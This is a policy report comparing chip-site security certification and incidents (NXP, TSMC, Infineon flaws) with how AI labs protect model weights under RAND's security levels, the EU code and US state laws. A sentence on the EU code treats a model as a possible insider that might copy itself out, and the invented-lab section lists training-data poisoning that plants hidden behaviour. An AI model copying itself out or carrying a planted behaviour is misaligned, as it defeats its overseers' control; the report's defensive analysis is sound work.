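The intrusion at the Dutch chip maker NXP is a harder case for site certification because the intruders took chip designs, which the scheme exists to protect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) reports that the Chinese-linked group Chimera was in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020, reading employees' communications and stealing designs. The Dutch newspaper NRC first reported the intrusion in November 2023.

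The hackers started with credentials from earlier data leaks. They also guessed passwords by brute force and changed phone numbers to get around two-factor authentication, SC Media reports. NXP did not notice the break-in for about two years. It was discovered through another victim, the airline Transavia, whose reservation systems hackers entered in September 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*.

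NXP confirmed that it had lost intellectual property. It said it had not told the public because there was little risk that anyone could use the data to replicate its designs. That is a reasonable answer about counterfeit chips, but it does not address attacks on genuine ones. A leaked layout can lower a chip's score below the level its certificate requires. It is not publicly known whether the stolen files included designs of certified security chips.

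NXP certainly had certified sites at the time. BSI issued the nine NXP certificates on its March 2020 list within the two years before, almost exactly while Chimera had access. The French authority certified others:

| Site | Certification | Area covered | Who runs the IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP Munich North | ANSSI, 2017 | One closed area on the second floor, for software development | NXP, remotely |
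| Akquinet data centre near Hamburg | Site security target of October 2017, revised in 2019 and 2020 | NXP's locked cage of servers | NXP, remotely |
| Sii in Gdańsk | ANSSI, June 2019 | One office floor | Mostly NXP |
| NXP Bangkok | On BSI's list of March 2020 | Parts of a plant where NXP handles security products | NXP, remotely |

For Munich, ANSSI (2017) confirmed five life-cycle components, including ALC_DVS.2, after an evaluation by the French laboratory Serma. The site's own description, Zittlau's *Site Security Target Lite – NXP Munich North* (2017), lists a remote hacker as a threat, as Sii's does, and NXP was about to face one. But Zittlau also assumes that NXP's remote servers and the encrypted connection to them will meet all the relevant life-cycle requirements. The evaluators could therefore pass the Munich office without examining the servers its engineers depended on.

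Such an assumption is legitimate if somebody evaluates the other end. In NXP's case, the other end may have been the data centre in Norderstedt, just outside Hamburg, that *Site Security Target Lite Akquinet Hamburg* (Bouly, 2017) describes. Many organisations use the building, but the scope includes only what NXP does in its own cage. Engineers design chips there remotely. In Bouly's example, an engineer in Glasgow works on a server in the cage. According to the 2020 edition, NXP revised the document in January and March 2019 and in June 2020, so it appears to have maintained the certification during and after the intrusion.

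Bouly also assumes that NXP itself will put the data it wants to keep secret in the cage and encrypt the connection to its own network. So the Munich office relies on the servers, and the cage protects data only if NXP uses it properly. Encryption doesn't protect against someone who logs in with an engineer's stolen password, because the intruder's traffic travels through the same encrypted line as the engineer's. Stopping the intruder then depends on how NXP manages accounts, resets phone numbers and watches for odd logins, and the Munich and Norderstedt sites control little of that.

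Two accounts of the theft fit this evidence. Chimera may have stayed in the ordinary corporate network and copied designs of ordinary chips, without touching any certified area. NXP did try to separate its security work from the rest of the company. According to BSI's page on the Bangkok plant, NXP stored security products there in classified areas and used IT that its security unit provided and managed. Alternatively, Chimera may have reached the security unit's servers with valid credentials, in which case the certified measures failed against an attacker they were meant to stop. The published certificates don't show which account is right, and NXP would also have had trouble finding out, since it overlooked the intruder for two years.

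NXP passed later evaluations. BSI (2024) certified eleven of its buildings in Hamburg, again with ALC_DVS.2, from April 2024 to April 2026. The public summary lists the buildings and the work done in them but does not indicate whether the evaluators examined how the hackers had got in or what NXP had changed since.

### Malware and cameras at TSMC

On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus spread through computers and production tools at the Taiwanese factories of TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker. An employee had made a mistake while installing software on a new tool, and the virus spread once the tool was on the network. Two days later, TSMC (2018) reported that it had recovered about 80% of the affected tools and expected the outbreak to cost about 3% of its third-quarter revenue. In the same statement, reposted by Design & Reuse, TSMC said that the virus had not compromised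 confidential information. In its 2018 annual report, TSMC added that the malware had arrived inside the new equipment and that its firewall controls had not effectively stopped its spread.

The European site requirements are about confidentiality and integrity, so they mostly do not cover a virus outbreak that stops production. But a virus that can stop a tool could perhaps also alter what the tool does, and a saboteur might use the same route. An evaluator should therefore treat the outbreak as a failure of network separation, even though nothing was stolen. TSMC was on BSI's list in March 2020, but a two-year certificate on that list could have been issued before or after the August 2018 outbreak. The list therefore does not show whether the affected factories were certified at the time.

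The later case at TSMC involved no hacking. Chen Li-ming, an engineer at TSMC's Fab 12, left to join the marketing department of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking equipment. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked two former colleagues, Wu and Ko, for confidential information, according to prosecutors (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The secrets, which included details of the etching equipment for TSMC's newest process, known as 2-nanometre, left the company as photographs. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used the material to improve its own etching machines and win a bid for that process (Taipei Times, 2026).

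TSMC itself detected irregularities, investigated, and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025, up to two years after the first request. Prosecutors arrested six people, according to Fortune (2025). On 27 April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and fined the subsidiary 150 million Taiwan dollars (about 5 million US dollars), according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026). Four others received sentences of up to six years, according to Newswav's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. The judge found that Chen mainly wanted to do better at work, according to Good Morning America. Tokyo Electron had already dismissed an employee over the case.

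It is unclear whether Fab 12 held a site certificate during those two years. Even if it did, the certificate might not have covered the secrets that Chen wanted, because smartcard chips use much older processes than 2-nanometre. The method of theft is still relevant to site security. Wu and Ko would have passed background checks, because they were ordinary employees until a former colleague asked them for a favour. The usual network controls monitor file transfers, so they would miss a photograph of a screen or a printout. The ban on cameras and the two-person rule, which the European list reserves for critical material, might have helped.

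### Flaws that a secure site reproduces faithfully

Even a perfectly guarded site can ship a chip with a mistake in it. Site evaluators thoroughly check configuration management, which ensures that the product contains exactly the code the developer approved, including any errors. Finding those errors is the job of the product's evaluators, who missed two flaws in the cryptographic software of Infineon, a large German maker of security chips.

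The first, called ROCA, became public in October 2017, when researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues described how Infineon's library generated RSA keys. An RSA key is safe if nobody can work out the two secret primes whose product is published in the public key. To save time, the library built every prime in the form *p = j·M + (65537^a mod M)*, where *M* is a fixed product of many small primes and only *j* and *a* vary. A prime of this form leaves one of relatively few remainders when divided by *M*. This pattern is detectable in the public key, so an attacker can recognise a weak key at once and then recover its primes with far less computation than a properly random key would require. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards. Security evaluators had certified chips that used the library.

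EUCLEAK, which the French company NinjaLab published in September 2024, describes a way to extract private signing keys from Infineon chips. To sign a message with the ECDSA method, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes *s = (h + r·d)/k*, where *h* is derived from the message, *r* is public, *d* is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo a public number. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can compute the private key as *d = (s·k − h)/r*. Infineon's division step took a slightly different time for different numbers, so an attacker with a probe close to the chip can measure the differences in its electromagnetic emissions and work back to *k*.

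NinjaLab demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a USB device for logging in to accounts, and found the same weakness in two newer Infineon chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis. Those evaluations took place between 2010 and 2024, along with nearly 30 certificate maintenances, according to a passage of the paper quoted in a comment on Schneier on Security (2024). The practical danger is limited, because the attacker needs the device in hand and may also need a PIN or password. The flaw has a medium severity score of 4.9 out of 10, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. Even so, AVA_VAN.5 evaluators are supposed to look for this kind of attack. In late 2024 the security firm NCC Group began trying to reproduce it for a client, as Kondziela (2025) describes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel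 Attacks*.

Eighty misses in a row are hard to attribute to bad luck. If each evaluation had been an independent attempt with even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be under 2%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 45%. Either each evaluation had a tiny chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations were not independent. Many of them probably were not, since evaluators routinely accept earlier results for a component that has not changed, a practice that site certification also depends on.

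The same team had already extracted a key in 2021 from an NXP chip in Google's Titan login device, also by exploiting electromagnetic leakage. Roche's *EUCLEAK* notes that the chip was last certified under Common Criteria in 2015.

### Who pays the evaluator

One explanation for such failures is that manufacturers choose and pay their own evaluators. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares this arrangement with the Ware Report, a 1970 American report on computer security, which recommended that inspectors act for the authority responsible for the system. Under the Orange Book, which followed, the NSA evaluated products itself. Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer hires a commercial laboratory and has a reason to choose one that asks few questions and finishes quickly.

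The defence is that the certification body makes the final decision, and a laboratory that does poor work can lose its government licence. Murdoch and colleagues accept that this is the intended safeguard but doubt that the threat of losing a licence is real. They knew of no laboratory that had lost one, and some laboratories with high standards complained that those standards had lost them business. Neither observation is conclusive, because a regulator can correct a laboratory in private before revoking its licence, and a laboratory that loses a customer has an obvious reason to blame its own high standards.

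The researchers' best example is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type their PIN. It was required to detect or withstand the addition of any device for tapping PINs. But a criminal could tap them by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs unencrypted, and a compartment at the back had room for the tapping device. The terminal was reputed to have passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no certification body had reviewed the work, and the researchers could not find out which laboratory it was. The episode partly supports the defence, because the laboratory failed where nobody supervised it. The Infineon chips are the counterexample, since they went through the full procedure, including official review.

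The customer also decides how much to certify, and Murdoch and colleagues argue that economic pressure leads companies to certify what is most expedient. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant module for storing banks' keys, had the highest rating under the American FIPS-140 standard, but the evaluation left out the software that enforced the rules banks cared about. That software let an attacker make two weak 56-bit keys, find each by trying all the possibilities, and join them into one 112-bit key that the module trusted. In 2001 the search took about two days, because it needed at most 2 × 2^56 attempts instead of 2^112. The attacker could then read the other keys. NXP's certification has the same weakness because it covered rooms but assumed their network was secure, although nobody has shown that Chimera exploited this.

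Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and evaluation*, warn that certification can become "security theatre", meant to reassure customers or regulators. How far this applies to a site depends on who is harmed when its security fails. A terminal maker loses little when criminals empty a shopper's account, so it has little reason to want a strict evaluator. A chip maker is harmed directly if its designs are stolen, so NXP had good reason to want Sii's floor in Gdańsk to be secure. This incentive is weaker when the harm falls on others, such as phone users whose keys were stolen. There are also few evaluators, and they tend to work with the same customers for a long time. Serma or its predecessor evaluated the 2010 Gemalto card, NXP's Munich office and Sii's floor. Long relationships help an evaluator know where to look, but they also give it a large customer it would not want to lose.

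The reply has a further difficulty in Britain, where GCHQ was the authority responsible for the Common Criteria in 2012, according to Murdoch and colleagues. According to the Snowden documents, GCHQ broke into Gemalto, though nothing in them suggests that it used evaluation reports to plan its attacks. Still, certification bodies share site audit reports that list open faults, so a company deciding whether to commission an audit would want to know which of those bodies belong to an intelligence service.

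### Whether certified sites lose less

These incidents don't show whether certification reduces theft. Certified sites failed, or may have failed, to prevent some losses, but the news doesn't report the thefts that a wall or a two-person rule prevented. The companies that seek certificates also hold the most valuable secrets, so they would probably attract more attacks than uncertified companies even if their security were better.

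The published accounts of these incidents don't compare theft rates at certified and uncertified sites, and such a comparison would be hard to make from public information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves succeed at 2% of uncertified sites each year and that certification halves the rate. Over ten years, forty uncertified sites would suffer about eight thefts and forty certified sites about four. If only one theft in four became public, the known cases would number two and one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Newspapers reported the NXP theft about four years after the hackers left, and the operation against Gemalto became public only through a leak from the attackers' side.

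## Security demands on AI labs and who checks them, 2024 to 2026

Stolen weights give a thief the whole product, whereas stolen chip designs help a thief attack or copy a chip. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, explained that anyone who holds a model's weights needs only its architecture and computing power to use it. The architecture is the structure of the model before training, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words, while training had reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

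By then, at least one and arguably two models that were among the most capable of their time had leaked. RAND cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The size of a frontier model's weights, which fill terabytes, helps defenders. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second. If the hardware limits all data leaving the room to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes 23 days, which gives the security team that long to notice. Some experts RAND interviewed thought this limit extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

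### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

RAND's report is the origin of the five-level scale that companies and regulators now use when they discuss the security of AI labs. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. It first sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), and then defined a security level (SL) for each class. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which include rough resources for a single operation:

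| Attacker | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical case | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
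| OC4 | 100, with state support | A year | $10 million | Ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of a leading state | SL5 |

An insider has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, but already has some access. RAND put the two in one class because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

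To decide what each level needs, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords, bribing staff, getting an agent hired, reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and a military takeover of the building. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes were out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a lab that plans only for criminals and insiders can leave them open. The scores may well be too low, because several national security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

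The levels are cumulative. SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services properly. At SL2, the lab keeps its weights only on servers, guards its data centres and has outsiders review its security. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. The lab gives fewer people access to the weights, makes them work through software that is hard to copy from, and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems. SL4 moves the most important protections from software into hardware. It includes confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read.

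At SL5, the lab keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model. The lab supervises everyone who enters, and its protection equals what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. An attacker would have to get through eight independent layers of security to reach the weights, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. RAND concluded that no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

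The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some believed the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND said its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so there is no official test for SL3. A lab that claims to be at SL3 is relying on its own interpretation of a list written to inform security teams.

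### Specifying the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard, published in March 2026. It starts from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and adds or tightens controls where SL5 requires it. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware.

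In this design, the lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", each within one building, which hold the weights and run only code that the lab has tested and signed. A researcher in a San Francisco office could join the wider network but not access the weights. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. A physical limit on outgoing data should stop a thief even if every other defence fails. Data that exceeds the limit has to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

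The buildings follow part of ICD 705, the American rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Thiergart and colleagues change those rules in one important way: the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, and the lab's own vetting replaces a government clearance. Accreditation, the most important step for a building, therefore doesn't require an outside inspector, although this is an early draft and they invite changes.

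They also list unsolved problems. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, a more serious version of the problem with background checks at chip plants. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has altered. Commercial AI chips also fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depends on the computer's main processor. Makers of such chips don't promise protection against physical attacks.

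Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method for model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training cheaper or models better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The 20 experts at their workshop worried most about people, because an employee can give away an insight in a conversation. They found 44 routes to theft and judged several, including exposed passwords and former employees, feasible even for amateurs. A lab that thinks spies are more likely to go after its weights than its insights could sensibly aim for SL4 for the weights and only SL2 for the insights.

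RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for SL5 data centers that run trained models for users, with devices that let data flow in only one direction. The design addresses serving users at SL5, for which the 2024 report had no ready solution.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, has also begun work on this subject. Its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft for public comment, sets out the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. NIST's workshop on 23 July (NIST, 2026) included sessions on the Task Force's SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The SL3 standard could matter soonest, because labs might be able to meet it soon. An agreed text would also give inspectors specific requirements to check.

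### Thefts at AI developers

An employee committed the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents while working there, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding had used the documents, which concerned AI chip technology, to build a startup in China.

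The defence argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning a company's staff rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury took three hours to reject this. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September the engineer was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. That is a small deterrent to anyone who thinks they could start a company with such documents.

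Ding was the kind of insider RAND puts in OC3. But a lab could meet SL3 for its weights and still lose these papers, because they are closer to the insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe than to weights.

Outsiders have also gained access to AI labs' systems, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on lab security. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, on the day the company began a limited release. The group seems to have gained the use of the model, which is much less serious than having its weights, since the company can cut off access. But it got in through a supplier, and RAND's list has a separate category for suppliers.

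### What the rules require

The most detailed rules on protecting weights are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this in other ways. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on such models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

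Signatories must protect each model against theft until they publish its weights or delete them. Models weaker than one that anyone can already download are exempt, which is sensible because a thief would gain little. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" stating which attackers, including insiders, it intends to withstand. It must then meet a list of objectives, each with a measure attached.

The code's measures for protecting model weights include a register of every device that holds a copy, alerts when somebody copies them to a device the company does not manage, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and restricted entry to data centres. The company must check at least every six months who has access. To guard against insiders, it must carry out background checks, training and occasional tests of staff integrity. The code counts the model as a possible insider, so the company must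 also run models in isolated environments to stop them from copying themselves out.

A signatory may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective, much as a chip maker may under the European site requirements, but it must justify the change in a report to the Commission's AI Office. It also explains there how far its security matches international standards or other guidance, and the code gives RAND's report as an example. The AI Office normally gets the report unredacted, but the code provides for no visit to confirm the company's account. Signatories need regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and each signatory judges its own expertise. A large lab with a strong security team could reasonably conclude that it needs no such reviews.

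California's SB 53 requires less. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer and how it approaches national and international standards. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require the developer to meet a particular standard or let anyone inspect its security.

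The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the California State Assembly's (2025) analysis of the bill. If an intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it, the theft would not meet that condition. Regulators could therefore remain unaware of the most worrying kind of theft, just as the public learned of the NXP intrusion only years later.

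New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template, so New York's weight-security requirements are probably close to California's.

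Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, requires a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, as California does, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins (2026) note that California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

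| Rule | Theft of weights | Standard | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Covered until the weights are public or deleted | RAND's report as an example; the company sets its own goal | Only if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
| California SB 53 | Covered for unreleased weights | None named; the company describes its approach to standards | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Not required |
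| Illinois SB 315 | Covered for unreleased weights | None named; the framework must incorporate recognised best practices | Yearly audit from 2028 |

The Illinois audit tests a developer against the requirements for its framework, but the developer writes the framework and so, as under the EU code, largely chooses which attackers to defend against. An auditor would have a lot to check at a company that promised to keep out determined spies. A company that described modest measures and carried them out faithfully might pass more easily, unless the auditor or the attorney general decided that those measures fell short of recognised practices.

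### What the labs promise

Some labs have tied their own policies to RAND's levels. According to a review by AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies, Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of several dangerous capabilities, from about SL2 to about SL4. The highest recommendation applies when AI does research on AI with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch objects that the recommendations lack details and that there is no way to hold the company to them.

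The SL5 Task Force gives almost the same situation, a lab approaching fully automated AI research, as a primary reason for needing SL5. Google's recommendation for that point is therefore one level below the Task Force's target. In RAND's terms, the lower level is meant to withstand an operation by 100 people with $10 million, and SL5 one by 1,000 people with $1 billion.

Anthropic's policy defines its own standard, ASL-3, which should make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and Anthropic reported that it had put the standard in place. Protection against most attackers is a weaker goal than RAND's top two levels, since nearly all attackers are criminals or amateurs and the rest have the most resources.

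The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the frontier companies are at roughly SL3, but nobody outside the labs can confirm this because there is no common test. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that both companies take the higher levels seriously. Their contribution does not commit either company to reaching SL5 by a given date.

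### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

Companies that sell online services to other businesses, including AI developers, commonly show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. These are the usual outside checks on an AI company's security, and both long predate concerns about stolen model weights.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are compulsory, and the company can add criteria for availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

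The company describes the system being examined and the controls it relies on. Suppose one control requires a manager to approve every grant of server access. The accountants pick 25 grants from the past year, find 24 approvals, and report one exception. A customer learns that the company usually follows this rule, but not whether too many people have access or whether any of them could steal the weights, unless the company has a control that covers those risks.

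The scope matters as much as the sample. A company might have the service its customers use examined but leave out its training cluster, which would hold the weights of unreleased models. It can also exclude its cloud provider and state what it assumes the provider does. The same arrangement let Sii's office in Gdańsk pass while NXP ran most of its IT.

ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages its information risks, falls short for AI labs for the same reason it does for chip factories. An ISO 27001 audit catches careless management, a common cause of breaches, but it doesn't assess whether the defences would hold against a particular attacker.

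RAND's benchmarks rely on other kinds of test. From SL3 up, an outside team that knows the design and code tries to break in, and also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, the lab keeps trying to smuggle out its own weights, both by hand and automatically. The EU code also calls for frequent exercises of this sort, but "as appropriate".

### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

The most ambitious proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, which covers both the safety and the security practices of leading AI companies. It favours examining the whole organisation, with deep and timely access to private information and continuing checks between audits. It also grades audits by "AI Assurance Levels", which measure how much confidence an outsider can have in the findings. RAND's levels instead grade how strong an attacker the defences should stop. A lab with excellent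 defences could still have a low assurance level if nobody has examined them closely, so a reader needs both grades.

Lawmakers have also moved toward outside audits. According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that large developers would hire. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system could work. IAPS, the think tank that published *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, argues for writing the standard in stages, starting from current best practice and ending with defences against skilled state attackers. Companies could then show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are, and governments could require a given security level for purchases or exports.

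One objection is that AI developers pick and pay their own auditors. Critics of the Common Criteria blame the same arrangement for lenient testing laboratories. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats this as a risk and discusses alternatives. Licensing auditors would help if the government actually withdrew licences, but under the federal draft developers would still hire them.

An auditor who can see everything is also a target for bribery and hacking. RAND's 38 routes include vendors with access to information and access that the organisation itself approved. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has drawn up a matrix that matches kinds of outside access to frontier models with their risks. Security audits may pose less of this risk than audits of a model's behaviour, since the auditor seldom needs the weights. The lab could put a meaningless file the size of the weights in the enclave, and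 the auditor could see whether a team can get it out.

How often to audit labs is harder to settle. Leading developers change their models and systems many times a year, so a yearly audit can be out of date within weeks. Continuous checking would solve that, but it would cost more and give outsiders a permanent presence inside the lab.

The lack of an agreed standard is probably the most serious obstacle for now. In a separate study of industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND concluded that a working system of security compliance needs capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Illinois will have verification and fines from 2028. Unless somebody finishes a standard before then, its auditors will have to judge a lab's protection of its weights mainly against the lab's own promises.

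## How far the method carries over to AI labs and model weights

Auditors who have to judge an AI lab before there is an agreed standard could borrow from the smartcard industry, which already has a format for describing a site, a list of requirements and evaluators who visit. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to certify AI labs this way. Thiergart and colleagues drafted requirements for the highest security level, but in their draft the lab's own security chief accredits its buildings. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outsiders examine a company's information security along with its other practices. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme for hardware, software, personnel and facility security.

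The comparison below is therefore original analysis. It applies the 2007 procedure and version 3.1 of the European site requirements to an invented company, and no certification body has endorsed the verdicts.

### An invented lab in five places

Suppose a company called Larkfield has a research office in Munich and trains its models in its own data centre in northern Sweden. It serves customers on machines it rents from a cloud provider in Ireland. A contractor in Kraków writes the software that runs the models for customers, and many of the Munich engineers work from home two days a week. The weights of Larkfield's best model fill two terabytes.

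Larkfield could split all this across several documents. The Irish buildings have other tenants and the contractor has other clients, so the provider and the contractor could each get their own certificate. Larkfield would write a site security target for Munich and Sweden and treat the engineers' homes as an extension of the Munich office. Under version 3.1, evaluators assess a company's concept for remote work while auditing a representative site and do not have to visit the homes.

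| Part of the site security target | Larkfield's draft |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Munich: research, training code, approval of exports. Sweden: training and storage of the weights. Homes: work on source code only |
| Conformance claims | The 2022 Common Criteria; ALC_CMC.4, ALC_CMS.4, ALC_DVS.2 and ALC_LCD.1; suitable against high attack potential |
| Threats and policies | An administrator copies the weights to a disk. An intruder with an engineer's password sends them out over the network. Somebody alters training data to plant a hidden behaviour. Policy: two people approve every export |
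| Objectives | Nobody can copy the weights alone. Any large outflow is slow enough to stop. Only approved code and data reach the training machines |
| Extended components | A new requirement for sites that go on running the model after training |
| Security requirements | The four ALC components, with an argument that they meet the objectives |
| Summary specification | What Larkfield does in each place, and what it expects from the provider in Ireland and the contractor in Kraków |

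The draft leaves out the delivery requirement because Larkfield sends its customers answers and never the weights. The draft is short, but it names places, activities and attackers, which a reader could not learn from a statement that a lab is "at SL3".

### Weights as critical material

The Joint Interpretation Library classifies information by how many people have it and how tightly the developer controls it. Nobody knows a model's weights the way an engineer knows a circuit, so for Larkfield the relevant count is the people who could copy the file. If only a few people could, and each strictly needs that access, the weights belong in the "critical" class.

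The Joint Interpretation Library created the class above it, "very critical hardware design", for chip data that is both huge and useless without specially made tools. A two-terabyte file of model weights meets only the first condition, because anyone with enough money can rent the machines that run a model. The size of the weights slows down copying but gives little protection once they have been copied.

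Larkfield's practice also has to match the label. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that labs mostly store weights in data centres but sometimes still keep them on researchers' own hardware. If an evaluator finds a copy on a workstation in Munich, the room becomes a high security area by definition, but the evaluator is more likely to conclude that Larkfield's weights are "sensitive" at best.

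A model's outputs are harder to classify. Thiergart and colleagues count them among a lab's critical assets, because someone who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model. The Joint Interpretation Library warns of a similar effect with discarded disks and papers, where many harmless items can be sensitive together. Larkfield sells its outputs, so it can't lock them away. The best it can do under site rules is treat bulk collection as a threat and watch for it.

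### Which requirements Larkfield could meet

Once the weights are critical, the strictest rules in version 3.1 apply to every place that holds them.

| Requirement | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walls that resist for longer than guards take to arrive | Sweden, Ireland | Met at a well-built data centre, once somebody has measured both times |
| Logged entry with two authentication factors | Sweden, Ireland | Met |
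| Encryption of classified data in transit and on removable media | All | Met |
| No wireless connection to development networks | Munich, Kraków | At a cost: a cable to every desk |
| No administrator rights for developers on the systems they work with | Munich, Kraków | At a cost: slower experiments |
| Backups as secure as the original | Sweden | At a cost: a second room of the same standard |
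| Two people present for all access to critical material | Sweden | Depends on what counts as access |
| No remote access to networks that handle critical material | Munich, homes | At a cost: fewer people can see the weights, and none from home |
| No shared computing environment for critical material | Ireland | In conflict with ordinary cloud service; possible on reserved machines |
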